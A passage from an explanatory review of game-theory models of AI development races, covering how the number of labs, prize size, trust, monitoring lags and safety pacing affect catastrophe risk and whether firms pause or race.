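| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The race stops getting faster at four labs only because the labs have no more computing power to move into capability research.

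Gan chose this assumption to isolate the labs' incentives, and doesn't offer it as an estimate of how much danger a real newcomer would add. The alternative is that every lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of what three labs produce together. The hurdle is then

3r + 3k(1 − 1/N) × prize / (prize + N × existing business),

where r is the discount rate and k measures how much a head start matters. This comes to 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. Each of five labs therefore goes exactly as fast as each of two, and more slowly than each of three.

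That doesn't make five labs as safe as two, because their combined hazard is two and a half times as large. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs with a fixed hazard per lab, each extra lab raised the total risk. With ten labs, the hurdle would fall to about 5.4 percent a month, and each lab would move much more slowly than in the three-lab race. But by the same formulas, the total probability of catastrophe would still be more than 90 percent.

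### How large the prize is and how much a small lead matters

When each of Gan's labs adds its own hazard, the contest affects its speed in the same way as in Polborn's formula. The incentive to be reckless is greatest when the number of firms is close to

1 + √(1 + π),

where π is the prize divided by what a firm has to lose apart from the prize. For Polborn that is the loss in a catastrophe, and for Gan it is a lab's existing business. With π at 0.1, the worst number is two. With π at 3, as in Gan's example, it is three, and with π at 15 it is five. When the prize is very large, a firm's chance of winning it is most of what the firm would lose in a catastrophe. New rivals reduce that chance, so the firm has less to be careful about.

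Polborn's claim that two firms are the worst case therefore holds only if the prize is no larger than the loss. Polborn considers this condition mild, because if the prize were larger, a firm would give up a safe status quo for an even chance of the prize or a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble if the catastrophe were human extinction. But a company concerned only with its market value might, if leadership in AI were worth several times its present business. The condition is more plausible if executives consider their own and their families' lives, and not only shareholders' losses.

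In Polborn's model, adding firms reduces the risk less when a small lead matters more. Going from two firms to ten cuts the probability of catastrophe by about three fifths when α is 1, but only by about a sixth when α is 30, because in a very decisive contest one large jump captures most of the prize however many rivals there are. If α is high enough, every firm drops all its restrictions, and the number of firms no longer matters. The importance of a head start also has a large effect in Gan's model. With three labs, halving it from the baseline lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 49 percent, while doubling it makes the labs race at the maximum speed.

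The assumptions push in these directions:

| Assumption | More firms raise the risk if | More firms can lower the risk if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can cause the disaster | Only the winner can, or every firm can independently | The most reckless firm alone sets the risk |
| Where resources come from | Firms split a fixed pool and spend less of it on safety, or each new firm adds its own speed and hazard | Neither arrangement is enough by itself |
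| How much a small lead matters | Cutting safety greatly improves a team's chances (Armstrong and colleagues) | Cutting safety helps little and each team knows only its own capability |
| How large the prize is | The prize is several times the loss and there are still few firms | The prize is no larger than the loss and the most reckless firm sets the risk (Polborn) |

The effect of adding firms depends most on which firms can cause the disaster. A large prize or a decisive contest changes how reckless each firm is, but if every firm adds a separate danger, the total risk tends to rise with the number of firms even when each becomes more careful.

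Going from one firm to two, by contrast, raises the risk in all of these models. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent with one lab and 53 percent with two, and in Polborn's, a lone developer takes no risk. Mergers meant to reduce the risk can increase it if they leave more than one firm. In Polborn's model, with a prize of 0.1 and α at 30, merging ten firms into two would raise the probability of catastrophe from 34 to 42 percent, and only a further merger into one would lower it.

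## When each firm's expected payoff turns negative and why it stays in the race

A firm that quits a race with a shared catastrophic risk, unlike one that quits an ordinary patent race, still faces the danger its rivals create. It may therefore stay in the race even when its expected payoff is negative.

### What a firm compares

Three amounts are easy to confuse:

- the value of the race, which is what a firm expects before anyone knows who will win
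- the value of arriving first, which is what it expects at the moment it wins, when its technology may still turn out to be catastrophic
- the payoff from quitting, which is what it expects if it stops and its rivals carry on.

A firm stays in the race if its expected payoff from staying is higher than its payoff from quitting, even if both are negative. Its decision doesn't depend only on whether arriving first is valuable in itself.

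The race solved by hand earlier gives a number for each. In that race the prize is 1, every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, and a winner with speed x causes a catastrophe with probability x. Arriving first is therefore worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. The last column shows each firm's expected payoff if all of them kept to the speed that maximises their combined payoff.

| Number of firms | Value of the race | Value of arriving first | Quitting while rivals keep their speeds | Common slow speed |
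| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.54 | +0.77 | 0 | +0.54 |
| 2 | +0.17 | +0.58 | −0.17 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.23 | +0.20 |
| 4 | −0.085 | +0.46 | −0.256 | +0.15 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 0.085. All four would be better off if nobody developed the technology, since each would then get 0. But a firm that quits alone expects to lose 0.256, three times as much. If its three rivals then move to the three-firm equilibrium, they slow only from 0.271 to 0.25, and the firm that quit still expects to lose 0.234.

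If every firm kept to the common slow speed, each would expect a gain of 0.15 instead of a loss. But, as with three firms, any one of them could raise its own expected payoff to 0.32 by going faster, while the payoff of each of the others would fall to about 0.01.

A firm would even pay to join a race like this. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and entry costs 0.1. If staying out were safe, only two firms would enter, because a third would expect no gain from the race to cover its fee. But a third firm that stays out expects to lose 0.19 from the danger the other two create, so it pays the 0.1 and joins. A fourth, fifth and sixth firm join for the same reason. The seventh stays out because joining would improve its expected payoff by only 0.09, less than the fee. Each of the six then expects to lose 0.27, including the fee.

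These payoffs from quitting hold if rivals choose a speed once and keep to it. If rivals can react as the race goes on, a firm may lose less by quitting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm that pauses alone can benefit because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster.

### The critical number of firms

The payoff reaches zero at three firms because the loss happens to equal the prize. To find the general rule, let a catastrophe cost each firm D times the prize. If all N firms have speed x and the discount rate is r, each firm's payoff u is

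u = [x − (1 + ND)x²] / (r + Nx).

The condition for a firm's best speed, which was 1 − 4x = u when D was 1, becomes

1 − 2(1 + D)x = u.

Multiplying the first equation by r + Nx, then subtracting x times the second, gives

u = [(1 + D) − (N − 1)D] × x² / [r + (N − 1)x].

The term with (N − 1)D is the loss the N − 1 rivals would cause if the firm quit. The term with 1 + D is the firm's gain from staying in the race. The firm gets a chance at the prize, and if it wins safely, it also ends the race before a rival can cause a catastrophe. That gain is always positive, so no firm in this model quits, however large the loss.

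The value of the race is negative when the damage from rivals exceeds the gain from taking part, which happens when (N − 1)D is greater than 1 + D, or

N > 2 + 1/D.

Each firm's expected payoff turns negative when the number of firms exceeds a *critical number*, 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of the prize. The discount rate changes the size of the expected payoff but not its sign, so it doesn't affect the critical number. If a firm would lose a tenth of the prize's value in a catastrophe, the critical number is 12. If it would lose half, the number is four, and if it would lose ten times the prize, three firms are too many. With only two firms, neither expects a loss, because both slow down enough to keep the race barely worthwhile. Even when the loss is 100 times the prize, each accepts only a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe and expects to gain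 a tiny fraction of the prize.

In the fuller model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also keep racing above the critical number, where achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A negative value of achieving AGI could mean that the average firm loses when any firm gets there, or that even the winner loses. The second reading would be more extreme than anything in the hand-solved race, where the value of arriving first is always (1 + u)/2 and never falls to zero. The fuller model supports the first reading, because the effect of extra resources on risk reverses at the critical number. In the hand-solved race, the same reversal happens exactly where the average firm's payoff is zero. Extra resources bring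 the outcome sooner, so firms that expect to gain have more to protect and become more careful, while firms that expect to lose become less careful.

In Gan's model, payoffs never turn negative because a lab's stake can't fall below zero. In the earlier example, three labs with existing businesses worth 50 billion dollars each compete for a prize of 150 billion. If they race, each has a 25 percent chance of keeping a stake worth 100 billion on average, so its expected payoff is about 24 billion after discounting. That is a gain measured from zero, but a loss of 26 billion if the lab could have kept its 50 billion without the race.

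Changing the starting point from which the payoff is measured changes its sign but not the lab's decision. Suppose one lab closes its capability research and adds no further hazard, while the other two continue at the racing speed. The chance of survival rises to 40 percent, but the lab has only its existing business left, with an expected value of about 19 billion. Staying in the race has an expected value of 24 billion, so the lab stays. Under a common rule, each lab would expect about 79 billion.

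### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

It seems natural to expect that a large enough catastrophe would frighten everyone out of the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that it wouldn't. Two players are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gets its whole value V. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. With a probability s that the system is safe, the payoffs are:

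- leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I
- follower: −(1 − s)D.

A player deploys when leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − s)D, is in both payoffs, so it disappears from the comparison. What remains is sV > I, or

V > I/s.

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. The survival threshold is the value at which the leader would expect to gain from deploying, which requires

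V > [I + (1 − s)D] / s.

In the earlier example, deployment cost 10 and was 90 percent safe. The next table keeps those numbers and varies the size of the catastrophe. Each threshold is the value AGI must have for the player or planner to deploy it.

| Loss to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
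| 10,000 | 11 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

Tan calls the range between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If AGI is worth 15 and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. If each would lose 1,000, the leader expects to lose 96.5 and the follower 100. Leading is better by 3.5 in both cases. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region by raising the survival threshold without changing the preemption threshold.

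Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If both sides could retaliate, a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. Its payoff from waiting is about zero and includes no catastrophe, so the more destructive the war would be, the larger the gain it would need to justify striking first. In Tan's AGI race, a firm that waits still faces the risk of catastrophe because its rival deploys.

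As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. The acceleration fits the model, but we would also see it if the people in charge thought the danger was small.

### Where the cancellation fails

The loss cancels only if a player's choice has no effect on the probability of catastrophe. That is a reasonable assumption when two players are both about to deploy equally dangerous systems, but a poor one for most of a race.

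Tan's own model assumes that safety improves with research time. Under its formula, if 23 months of research have made deployment 90 percent safe, another three and a half months would make it 93 percent safe. Suppose a player that holds back now expects its rival to deploy at that later date. Following then carries a 7 percent risk and leading a 10 percent risk, and the difference doesn't cancel. Ignoring discounting, the player leads only if AGI is worth more than

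(10 + 0.03D) / 0.9.

That comes to 14 if D is 100, 44 if D is 1,000 and 344 if D is 10,000. So a larger catastrophe does deter a player that can gain a few months of safety by waiting. If the rival would deploy the next day, waiting adds almost no safety and Tan's result holds again.

The cancellation also fails when a firm's speed adds to the danger, as it does in the hand-solved race. There the loss from rivals' catastrophes is the same whether a firm hurries or not, but the loss from its own catastrophes depends on its speed. For three firms and a 5 percent discount rate, the results are:

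| Loss relative to the prize | Probability of catastrophe | Value of the race | Quitting while rivals keep their speeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 31% | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 25% | 0 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 5.3% | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| 100 | 0.5% | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Making the loss 100 times as large cuts the probability of catastrophe to a fiftieth of what it was. The firms still stay in the race and still expect to lose from it, so this part of Tan's argument holds. But the size of the catastrophe greatly affects how fast they go.

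Tan considers one case in which the loss doesn't cancel, and there it makes the race worse. If a player believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, deploying first seems to protect everyone. Its advantage from leading then increases by

D × (its own probability of safety − its rival's).

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Suppose a player thinks its own system is 90 percent safe and its rival's 80 percent, and D is 100. The premium is 10, which offsets the entire expected loss from deploying, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth almost nothing. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their companies can't all be safer than one another, so at least some would be rushing because of a mistaken belief.

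Conversely, a player that thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's 90 percent would wait until AGI was worth 25, instead of the 12.5 it would require if the two were equally safe.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often compare it to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this view before arguing against it. In their example, two players get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gains a player 1 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races.

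Critics mainly object that racing alone may be worse than not racing, because the winner also suffers the catastrophe. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If racing alone is worse, the game becomes a *coordination game*. Each player wants to do what the other does, so both racing and both holding back are equilibria.

Three researchers at the think tank RAND worked out where one game turns into the other. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either of them accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A country that stays at the baseline against an accelerating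 rival has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. The left side is the extra benefit a country expects from accelerating alone. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent, so that this benefit is 16. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
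| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the shared cost is 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. If it is 30, the country loses 14, so neither country has a reason to break a mutual slowdown. But once its rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, at either cost. The shared cost then cancels out, as in Tan's model, because the country bears it either way. The two models differ mainly in that Tan assumes the rival is already racing, while Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens if it isn't.

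Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division in *Racing to Ruin*. When the risk is low relative to the profits from better technology, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They quote two AI executives from January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that." These answers fit either case, because firms in both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The cases differ in whether a firm would keep to a joint pause that it could break without being punished.

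### How much risk makes a pause stable

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, puts the dividing line in terms of the probability of catastrophe. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. A side that wins safely gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose D. A side that builds alone therefore expects (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of losing control. This is negative, and a mutual pause is stable, if

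p > W / (W + D).

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building an uncontrollable AGI is the same act as firing it. By the essay's formula, the expected payoff turns negative above a 50 percent probability of doom only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent.

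These limits apply to a pause that both sides keep. They don't make it rational to pause alone, because a side whose rival is building gains by building too at any probability below 100 percent. In a comment, the essay's author names an assumption behind this result, which is that only the winner's AI can cause doom. Suppose instead that each side's AI has its own independent chance p of doing so. Joining a race then adds danger, and pausing alone is better if

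p > W / D.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for pausing alone is about 11 percent, only slightly higher than for a mutual pause. Pausing alone is therefore almost as easy to justify as a mutual pause, provided that a second racer creates a separate danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for two states deciding whether to adopt a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's levels, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning. By the paper's formulas, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pausing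 while the rival races is worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than 8.9 times as bad.

In this model, a state can gain by pausing alone because it may still win, and its win would be safe. Pausing lowers the total risk from 15 to 12.3 percent and the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18.2 percent. The risk falls by about a ninth as much as the chance of winning, so pausing is better only if the catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. But a state with an 18 percent chance of winning hasn't stopped developing the technology, and its "pause" is closer to a slow and careful programme. If it really stopped and had no chance of winning, the risk would stay at 15 percent, so racing would be better however bad the catastrophe was.

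The models differ more in what counts as a pause and who can cause the disaster than in the logic of a race. The next table uses a 15 percent risk from racing for every model and shows how many times worse a catastrophe must be than winning is good. For the model of Abraham and colleagues (third row), it uses the same 18 percent chance of winning.

| What the model assumes | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing alone pays above |
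| --- | --- | --- |
| A side that pauses cannot win, and a second racer adds no danger | 5.7 | Never |
| A side that pauses cannot win, and each racer adds its own danger | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| The slower side can still win, but the danger is the same if its rival accelerated | 2.1 | Never |
| The slower side can still win, and its win would be safe | 1.6 | 8.9 |

For most people, the loss from human extinction would exceed all of these limits. It might not for a company that counts only its market value, or for someone who believes winning would bring an enormously longer life.

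In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a burst of speed gains less when the outcome of the race is less predictable, so doubling their uncertainty parameter lowers the limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. The two states may also prefer different choices if one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably still win, and the rival races even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

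### How sure a player must be of its rival

A mutual pause can be stable and still not happen, because each side has to believe that the other will pause. The LessWrong essay's payoffs imply how strong that belief must be. A side does better by pausing if the probability that its rival pauses is above

(1 − p)W / pD.

If the risk is 15 percent and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that comes to 63 percent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the figure falls to 6 percent.

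Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and note that a country can influence whether its opponent races. When doom is 99 times as bad, a side would have to be at least 94 percent sure that its rival will race before racing was the better choice. When doom is only nine times as bad, a 37 percent chance is enough, so two sides that both want to avoid a race can still end up in one because each doubts that the other will hold back.

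### Which risk belongs in the formula

All of these games offer each player only two choices. In the hand-solved race, a firm can choose any speed, and a complete halt is never stable. However large the loss, if everyone else has stopped, a firm can move slowly enough that its technology is almost certainly safe and have the prize to itself.

Whether a mutual halt is stable depends on the risk that a lone developer would face if it took as much care as it could, not the risk from racing. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as the prize is good, racing carries a 25 percent risk, and careful development by a single firm carries a 1 percent risk. A firm that broke the halt and developed carefully would expect 0.99 − 0.09, or 90 percent of the prize. It would therefore have reason to break the halt, even though the racing risk is well above the 10 percent limit in the LessWrong essay.

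If even the most careful development carried a 15 percent risk, the same firm's expected payoff would be 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, a loss equal to half the prize, and no firm would want to be the only one building. The critics are therefore right about a technology that nobody knows how to build safely. But when slow development is fairly safe, firms have to agree on a speed rather than a halt, and each can gain by going slightly faster than the others.

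## Whether firms can slow down by watching each other

In most of the models so far, each firm chooses only once, so no firm can respond to another's choice. Real AI companies watch one another for years. If a company slows down, its rivals may follow, and if it speeds up, it may set off a race it didn't want. In two papers, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much restraint firms can achieve by watching each other, without a regulator or a binding agreement. They assume in the first paper that a firm that stops can never restart, and in the second that firms can change speed whenever they like.

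### How far firms go when stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026, revised August 2026) models two firms that advance at the same pace and share a hazard that lasts until both have stopped. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

A firm that continues a moment longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the chance of losing them in that moment. The gain depends on the rival, and Fudenberg and Koh use two imaginary firms as limits. One is a "monopolist", whose rival never got past the starting level. The other believes that its rival will never get past the level it has now reached. That belief is too optimistic while the rival is still working,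 because the rival would win back some of the customers as it advanced.

In every equilibrium, the technology ends up between the points where these two firms would stop. To see why it can't go further, suppose both real firms have reached the point where even the optimist would stop. If one stops, the other then has a frozen rival and stops too, so each firm knows it can end the race by stopping. Continuing could bring it at most what the optimist expects from continuing, which is now less than it would get by stopping.

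The lower limit comes from the last firm to stop, whose rival has at least as much technology as the monopolist's rival. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from further progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

One of their examples shows how far apart the limits can be. Taking the model's unit of time as a year, the market grows at 30 percent a year while the firms advance, and the firm with better technology gets more of it. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. When the firms are level, one that believes its rival is frozen expects its profit to grow at 80 percent a year: 30 from the larger market and 50 from customers it takes from its rival. The hazard reaches 80 percent after about three and a half years. Their formulas give:

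| Who decides when to stop | Years of development | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms together, to maximise joint profit | 1.0 | 22% |
| The monopolist | 1.9 | 44% |
| A firm that believes its rival is frozen | 3.5 | 78% |

The firms' combined payoff is highest if they stop after one year, because gains in market share cancel out between them and only the 30 percent affects the total. Perfect observation guarantees that the race ends, but there is still an equilibrium in which they continue for the full three and a half years.

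If a technical lead wins much more market share than in this example, the firms can stop at different times, both before the upper limit. The first to stop accepts a smaller share. In return, its rival stops sooner than it otherwise would, because a weak competitor has fewer customers left to lose.

The upper limit also depends on where the hazard comes from. If each firm caused half of it, the limit in this example would rise from 3.5 years to 5.2, because a firm deciding whether to continue alone would face only half the hazard. The probability of catastrophe could then reach 97 percent. If the danger persisted after both firms stopped, there would be no limit, because stopping would only keep the hazard from growing. In this example, that is never worth more than 40 percent a year, while continuing is worth 80 percent to a firm level with its rival.

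### When firms notice a stop late

The argument for an upper limit fails if a firm can't be sure its rival will notice that it has stopped. Until the rival notices, the hazard continues and the firm that stopped loses customers.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms would already like to stop, provided the other did too. Continuing raises a firm's profit at 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent. The hazard is 1 a year, so a catastrophe comes after a year on average, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A firm's prospects, measured in years of its current profit, are:

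- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until the catastrophe
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If the rival takes a year on average to notice, stopping first is worth 4.7 years of profit, which is much better than racing. If the rival takes 20 years, it's worth only 1.07, and the firm does better to race on. The turning point is an average lag of

(hazard − a + b) / (discount rate × a),

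where a is the 50 percent and b is the 25 percent. That comes to 15 years. With a longer lag, racing forever is *self-enforcing*: as long as each firm expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping. An equilibrium in which both stop may still exist, but nothing moves the firms from one to the other.

Stopping is still just worthwhile even at a lag of fifteen years, when the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing before the catastrophe, because safe profits are worth so much more than a short race. But if the hazard were 0.6 a year and the discount rate 50 percent, stopping would be worthwhile only if the lag were shorter than 1.4 years. A slow response is a much greater obstacle for impatient firms whose technology is only slightly too dangerous.

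Even when detection is fast enough to end the race, each firm would rather stop second. With a one-year lag, a firm whose rival has stopped can expect 6.9 years of profit by racing until it notices, compared with 4.7 for a firm that stops first. Economists call this waiting game a *war of attrition*. While each firm waits for the other to stop, the technology advances past the earlier limit, but when detection is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average lag. Firms don't wait long when the reward for stopping second is small and the hazard is high.

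### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, as a company might be if its leaders thought the danger was imaginary. The outcome then depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational, which Fudenberg and Koh called *trust* in the July version and "perceived rationality" in the revision.

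Suppose that the average lag is two years and both firms are due to stop today. A firm could stop as planned, or it could keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped. If the rival is rational, stopping is worth 10 years of profit and waiting for proof is worth 5.5. If the rival never stops, stopping is worth 0.74 and racing on is worth 1.18. So the firm stops if

trust × 4.5 ≥ (1 − trust) × 0.44,

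which requires trust of about 9 percent. Stopping first, without a date that both firms expect, requires more. A rational rival would follow only after noticing, which makes stopping first worth 3.2 years of profit instead of 10. The firm then needs trust of about 17 percent.

These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- **Low trust.** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in catastrophe.
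- **Medium trust.** Rational firms can stop together, but they can also race forever, because neither would stop first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that is otherwise expected to race on, so rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection moves the thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof cheaper, so firms have less reason to stop on the agreed date. For the same example, the formulas give:

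| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% |

Two firms with trust of 8.3 percent can stop together if each takes four years to notice that the other has stopped. If better monitoring cuts the lag to two years, each would rather wait for proof of a stop, and every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. This remains true until the lag falls to just under seven months, when stopping first becomes worthwhile. Even then the improvement is gradual. The model shows only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 56 percent with a three-month lag and at most 30 percent with instant detection.

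The thresholds are low because the example assumes that racing is very dangerous and that the firms are very patient. With a hazard of 0.6, a discount rate of 50 percent and a one-year lag, the trust required rises to 78 percent for stopping together and 81 percent for stopping first. The direction of each effect is more informative than these figures, since nobody has measured how much AI companies trust one another in this sense.

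Monitoring doesn't help if the rival will never stop, because the leading firm alone is enough to keep the hazard going. This would be a bigger problem with more firms. If a firm is 90 percent sure that each rival would stop, and the rivals' types are independent, the chance that all of them would stop is 90 percent with one rival but only 59 percent with five.

### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", a less extreme choice than a permanent stop. It means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-maximising firms would slow down in this way without government intervention.

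Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. The safety standard advances at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. Only capability above the standard is dangerous, and the hazard may grow as the gap widens. Firms that are level with each other and with the standard can *pace* by advancing at speed g, which carries no risk, or *race* at speed 1.

Each unit of capability a firm gains raises the logarithm of its profit by a, and each unit its rival gains lowers it by b. With a = 2 and b = 1, a firm that gains a unit alone multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and if both firms gain a unit, each multiplies its profit by about 2.7. A "period" is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit.

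Because the hazard may change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard at which racing forever from the safety standard would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard. If the hazard is the same at every level above the standard, the effective hazard equals it.

Two cutoffs then determine what happens. The first compares racing together with pacing together. Racing makes each firm's profit grow at a rate of a − b, and pacing makes it grow at g(a − b). So racing adds growth of

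(1 − g)(a − b),

at the price of the hazard. With g = 0.5, this is 0.5. If the effective hazard is lower, a firm that starts level with its rival does better by racing, and no promise or threat can change its mind. Its rival can't go faster than it does, so it is sure of at least the payoff from a joint race.

The second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival always races. If the firm is ahead and level with the safety standard, it can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to speed g. Its rival advances either way, so the firm gives up only the growth from its own extra capability,

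(1 − g)a,

which is 1.0 in the example. If the effective hazard is higher than this, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps racing, so "always race" is no longer an equilibrium.

The next table shows these comparisons for a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3 per period, one of the values in the paper. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per period. The fourth column is for a leader so far ahead that its rival doesn't catch up.

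| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Patterns that are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Pacing only |

In general, only racing holds below 0.5, both racing and pacing hold from 0.5 to 1.0, and only pacing holds above 1.0. The lowest range would be the worst for society if the danger were modest for firms but large for everyone else, because the firms in this model count only their own profits.

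In the middle range, both firms are better off pacing, but one firm can't bring that about simply by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and the two then race, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along. If the leader expects its rival to start pacing once it catches up, slowing down is worthwhile, because both firms would then be permanently safe.

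Firms can sustain pacing in this range if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other ever races. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that always races.

Firms can also start pacing themselves too late. Suppose two firms, level with each other, have raced past the safety standard and are deciding whether to pause until it catches up. With a hazard of 0.75, their payoffs favour pausing only if the wait would be shorter than about 0.08 periods; with a hazard of 1.5, the limit is 0.23 periods. If the wait would be longer, they would lose too much growth while the danger continued, so they keep racing even under the pacing strategy. These limits are short partly because the example uses a high discount rate.

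Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping to it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1.0 to 0.2. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, faster safety progress also lowers the hazard during a race by keeping that gap smaller. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at close to the maximum rate at which a firm can advance.

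The most profitable arrangement for the firms isn't necessarily the safest. If profits grow quickly enough relative to the discount rate and the hazard, firms in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns running ahead of the safety standard than by pacing.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

An AI company usually has internal models that are more capable than the ones it sells. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this with a fixed *deployment lag*, L. A new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only L periods after the company develops it.

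A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds up a lead of (1 − g)L if its rival takes time L to find out. The rival may then race in response, but the firm keeps its lead. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes secret racing more tempting. In the middle range of hazards, firms keep pacing only if the lag is no longer than L*, the point at which racing secretly is worth as much as pacing.

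With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives the limits below. The last column compares the cheating firm's profit when its rival's response reaches the market with the profit pacing would have brought it by then. The comparison assumes that no catastrophe has occurred and leaves out the effect of the rival's response.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Extra profit from cheating by then |
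| --- | --- | --- |
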